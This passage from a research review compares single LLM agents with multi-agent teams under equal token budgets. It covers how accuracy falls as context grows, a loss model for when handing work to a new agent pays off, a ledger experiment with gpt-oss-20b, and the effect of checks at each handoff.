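At 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 3.9 points higher than the sequential team. The sequential workers saw the original question, the plan and the results of earlier steps, so they mainly lacked the reasoning behind those results. Withholding the question too, as in factored cognition, would probably reduce accuracy further.

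At high budgets, the single agent's lead over debate, role teams and ensembles shrank to less than a point. In all three of these designs, several agents work on the whole question. The two designs that divide the question into subtasks were still about 3 to 4 points behind, so the near-tie with debate is weak evidence for splitting a task. Debate also used more computation, because the budget was only an upper limit. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, a debate between copies of the Qwen model used about three times as many thinking tokens as a single Qwen agent, and the ratio was similar for DeepSeek.

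The single agent didn't win everywhere. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored higher than the single agent at every token budget (44.4% against 41.3% at 1,000 tokens).

The reversal at 100 tokens is weaker evidence for teams than it looks. Tran and Kiela say this budget is too small for useful reasoning, and the budgets weren't equal in practice. Google's limit is only a guide. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's sequential teams reported about 281 thinking tokens and scored 65.4%, while the single agent reported 84 and scored 36.8%. On the Qwen and DeepSeek models, where the limit held, the sequential team's average lead was only 2 points, compared with about 13 on the Gemini models. Asking the single agent to analyse the question before answering also raised its overall average at 100 tokens from 29.0% to 33.7%.

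*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) equalises budgets differently from Tran and Kiela. It counts every part of a team against its budget, including the planner and the agent that combines the results, which Tran and Kiela didn't fully do. It also lets team members draw on a shared pool, whereas Tran and Kiela gave each worker a fixed share. Counting every part makes the test harder for the team, but the shared pool makes it easier, so the single agent's lead wouldn't necessarily widen under this method.

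In Tran and Kiela's tests on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a sequential team. In 23 of the 124, the team wrote the correct answer in its reasoning but gave a different final answer. The team also considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent. This helped it find some answers that the single agent missed, but often led it away from the question.

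Newer models may lose less performance when a task is split between agents. When Tran and Kiela removed the limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team. That test didn't equalise computation, so it doesn't show that the handoffs were harmless.

### Corrupting the single agent's reasoning

Tran and Kiela tested what happens when an agent can't use its context well by damaging the reasoning Qwen3-30B wrote before answering, while leaving the question intact.

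| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced with random ones | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The team outperformed the single agent when most of the reasoning was random or masked, but not when it was deleted. This supports the principle that a team can win when a single agent's context is bad enough. It's less informative about long tasks, where the context is usually accurate but crowded. The test with added sentences is closest to that problem, and the single agent kept its lead in it.

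### How accuracy falls as the context grows

Models often fail to make perfect use of longer texts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens. The models' combined scores fell by an average of 24.3% when the maximum length rose from 128,000 tokens to a million. The loss was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7 without extended reasoning. Part of the decline may reflect missing text, because the researchers cut the middle out of texts that exceeded a model's limit.

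The kind of task mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.2's score for retrieving information fell from 88.2 to 47.3 over the longer range, while its score for learning from examples in the context was still 98.0. Scores for understanding code generally fell less than those for retrieval or question answering. A developer therefore can't use a model's advertised limit or a single retrieval test to predict how well it will handle a long piece of work.

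Losses also appear at lengths that many models officially support. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on texts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents didn't mention. GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

Accuracy also depends on where the evidence appears in the text. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. Like ordinary language models, it did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle. On another test, its accuracy was 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% on texts of around 20,000. Some of that drop may be because the longer texts came with different, possibly harder questions.

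In a small experiment, Anchan and Sen avoided this problem by using the same 100 arithmetic problems at every length. They placed irrelevant prose before each problem and asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to finish with an answer line in a set format. The final number was wrong in 5.5% of responses with about 100 tokens of context and in 6.0% with 63,000 tokens. But the share of responses without the answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Of the 51 responses that left it out at the longest length, 47 had the right number.

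This context barely affected the arithmetic but kept the model from following an instruction given 63,000 tokens earlier. A program that reads only the answer line would count all 51 responses as failures. Repeating the instruction next to the problem might fix much of this without splitting the task, although Anchan and Sen didn't test that.

### When a handoff is worth its cost

Anchan and Sen compare the accuracy lost as the context grows with the accuracy lost in handoffs to explain why some studies favour single agents and others favour splitting. Splitting wins once the loss from the growing context is larger.

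Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The values are plausible guesses, not measurements.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Number of steps in the task | Varies |
| c₀ | Tokens in the task statement | 1,000 |
| k | Tokens added by each step | 400 |
| s | Tokens in a handoff note | 300 |
| m | Steps done by each agent | Varies |
| g(c) | Loss on a step with c tokens in context | 0.002 + 0.000005c |
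| λ | Increase in loss per token of context | 0.000005 |
| h | Handoff cost | 0.02 |

If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is g = −ln(1 − ε). When ε is small, g is almost equal to it, so a loss of 0.02 means about a 2% chance of failure. Anchan and Sen use logarithms so they can add losses instead of multiplying probabilities. If the losses over a whole task add up to G, the chance that every step succeeds is e^(−G).

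At step t, the single agent has c₀ + kt tokens in context. If every step has a new agent, each agent after the first has c₀ + s + k tokens. Splitting into single steps wins when

Σ [g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)] > (L − 1)h

where the sum runs from t = 2 to L. The left side is the total loss avoided by starting with a short context, and the right side is the cost of L − 1 handoffs.

In the example, a new agent has a loss of 0.0105 per transaction, or 0.0305 with the handoff. The single agent's loss is 0.007 + 0.002t, which first exceeds 0.0305 at the twelfth transaction. Splitting still has the higher total loss at that point, because the earlier handoffs added more loss than they prevented, and later ones have to make up the difference.

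If the loss rises in a straight line, splitting into single steps first wins at the smallest whole number L greater than

2(h + λs) / (λk)

With the values above, this is 2(0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5, so the crossover is at 22 transactions. It comes later if the handoff hurts performance more or the note is longer, and earlier if the model degrades faster.

One transaction per agent is not the best split, though. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about

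m = √(2h / (λk))

Here that is √20, or about 4.47, so each agent should handle four or five transactions. The number rises when handoffs are more likely to introduce errors, and falls when each step adds a lot of context or the model handles long contexts badly. The table shows the chance of processing every transaction correctly under these assumptions.

| Transactions | Single agent | One transaction per agent | Five transactions per agent |
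|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 5% | 16% |

When each agent handles five transactions, splitting already wins on ledgers of eight transactions. The crossover at 22 therefore applies only to the smallest pieces, and a developer who tested only those might wrongly conclude that splitting doesn't help on shorter ledgers.

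A real model's accuracy may not fall in a straight line as its context grows. If accuracy doesn't fall with context, the single agent wins at every length, as Tran and Kiela's proof suggests. If accuracy falls for a while and then levels off, splitting can still win on long tasks, but only if the total loss a new agent avoids over its run exceeds the loss from one handoff. If accuracy stays level until the context reaches a certain size and then drops, each agent should do as many steps as fit below that size.

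Note length involves a similar trade-off. A longer note leaves out less but adds to the next agent's context, so it should grow only until another token causes as much loss as it prevents. On very long tasks, the note has to be almost perfect. If each handoff added just a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of completing a million steps would be at most about 37%, which is why MAKER passed the complete position of the disks to the next agent.

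The benefit in this model comes from the shorter context, so it doesn't require a second agent. One agent could write itself a note, clear its context and continue, and the same formulas would apply.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on generated ledgers with a starting balance of 50,000. The transactions included deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and holds that temporarily set money aside. Some later transactions released a hold or reversed a payment from 3 to 12 steps earlier, identifying it only by a number, so an agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note.

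The single agent processed the whole ledger in one conversation. In the split system, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a note listing the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems used gpt-oss-20b, with up to 512 tokens per transaction.

One of the two measured inputs to the prediction was the single agent's error rate as its context grew. It rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with more than 36,000. The increase was much steeper than in the arithmetic experiment, perhaps because each transaction depended on the earlier material, whereas the arithmetic came after irrelevant prose.

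Anchan and Sen estimated the other input, the handoff cost, on a separate set of 100 ledgers. They ran twelve transactions, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once starting from a note. Agents starting from the note made fewer errors, 2.0% against 5.2%, because their context was much shorter. After adjusting for context length, they estimated a handoff cost of 0.036 per note, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the experiment doesn't establish that the handoffs themselves reduced accuracy.

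From these inputs, they predicted that the split system would start to win at 10 transactions (uncertainty range 6 to 27). They then compared the systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. A ledger counted as a success if the agents correctly processed every transaction except fees and each note preserved the balance. They excluded fees because each fee depends on the balance, so one error makes every later fee wrong. The last two columns show how often the final balance was right, with fees included.

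| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, actual | Split system, predicted | Split system, actual | Right final balance, single agent | Right final balance, split system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The split system won at all three lengths on both measures. Its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. This tests the predictions better than the single agent's results do, because the error rates used to predict those results came from the single agent's own runs. Still, nine points is a wide margin for success rates this low. At 100 transactions, any result from 0% to 16% would have fallen within it.

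The experiment also doesn't test the crossover, because all three lengths are well beyond 10 transactions. Runs at 5, 10 and 15 transactions would show whether the single agent wins on short ledgers. They would be affordable, since all 40,600 model calls in the experiment cost about ten dollars. Anchan and Sen settled how to analyse the data only after completing the runs, so a repeat with the method fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

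The computation was only partly equal. Both systems had the same token limit per transaction, but the notes came on top of that limit. At 20 transactions, the split system generated 1,611 tokens per ledger and the single agent 806. At 100 transactions, both generated about 10,000, but the single agent read about ten times as much as the split system because it reread its growing conversation at every step. It also ran out of tokens on 5.1% of its calls, compared with 0.13% for the split system. Among ledgers where neither system ran out, the split system was ahead at every length, although there were only 12 such ledgers at 100 transactions.

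The paper is a preprint, and the experiment tests one small model on one task well suited to splitting. No transaction referred back more than 12 steps, and every note listed the last 12 transactions, so a correct note contained everything the next agent needed. In most work, nobody knows in advance how far back the relevant information lies. A stronger model might also degrade more slowly, which would move the crossover to longer ledgers. An ordinary program could keep such a ledger without errors, so the result helps test the theory but doesn't show how a company should do its accounts.

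### What a check at each handoff changes

Suppose a new agent's step fails with probability e, a checker catches a share q of the failures before the next agent starts, and a second attempt fails with probability r. The chance that the step is still wrong is then

T = e(1 − q) + eqr

−ln(1 − T) replaces the new agent's loss, g(c₀ + s + k), in the condition for splitting into single steps. In the example, e is about 1%. If the checker catches 90% of failures and the second attempt is as reliable as the first, T is about 0.1%, and the crossover falls from 22 transactions to 13. If the checker misses half the failures because whatever caused them also affects the checker, the crossover is at 17.

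Even a perfect checker would lower it only to 12, because Anchan and Sen assume that checking a step doesn't reduce the handoff cost. Likewise, in the canteen example, each day's plan could pass its check even though the coordinator hadn't mentioned the broken oven. Checking the note against the earlier work might help, but the checker would need to see that work.

Checks also use computation. In Anchan and Sen's equal-budget version, the tokens for the note, the check and a second attempt all come out of the agent's allowance for the step. If having fewer tokens for its own work makes the agent less reliable, a check can do more harm than good.

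These figures compare a split system that has a checker with a single agent that doesn't. If the single agent's transactions are checked equally well, the same formula gives a crossover of roughly 95 transactions. The check helps the single agent more because that agent makes more errors, while handoffs still hurt the split system's performance. This favours splitting off only the check for all but very long ledgers, provided that a checker can judge the eightieth transaction in a long run as well as one that follows a short note. Anchan and Sen suspect that a checker with a fresh context works better at a handoff than a self-check inside a long run, but they haven't tested this.

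### What the model leaves out

In the ledger, each agent finishes before the next one starts. Anchan and Sen treat pieces done at the same time as independent, so their formulas have no term for conflicting choices, such as pasta bake on consecutive days or a bird and a background in different styles.

Adding agents can also increase conflicts faster than handoffs. Five parallel agents form 10 pairs, and sixteen form 120. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of making incompatible choices, five agents would avoid all conflicts about 90% of the time, but sixteen would do so only about 30% of the time. The actual number of conflicts depends on which pieces interact, but a fixed handoff penalty per agent can't represent this growth.

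Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, reach a related conclusion about training. They calculate how many examples a system needs to learn a task when each specialised agent learns one part. The hardest part mostly determines this number if the parts are independent, but if they depend on each other, their difficulties add up and the advantage of separate agents shrinks. The result doesn't predict the accuracy of agents that are already trained, but it also shows that how the pieces depend on each other matters more than how many there are.

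Anchan and Sen also assume in their formulas that one failed step ruins the whole task. But a single agent with the full history might notice an old mistake and correct it. An agent working from a note can do this only if the note contains evidence of the mistake. Where such corrections are common, the single agent should keep its advantage on longer tasks than the formulas predict.
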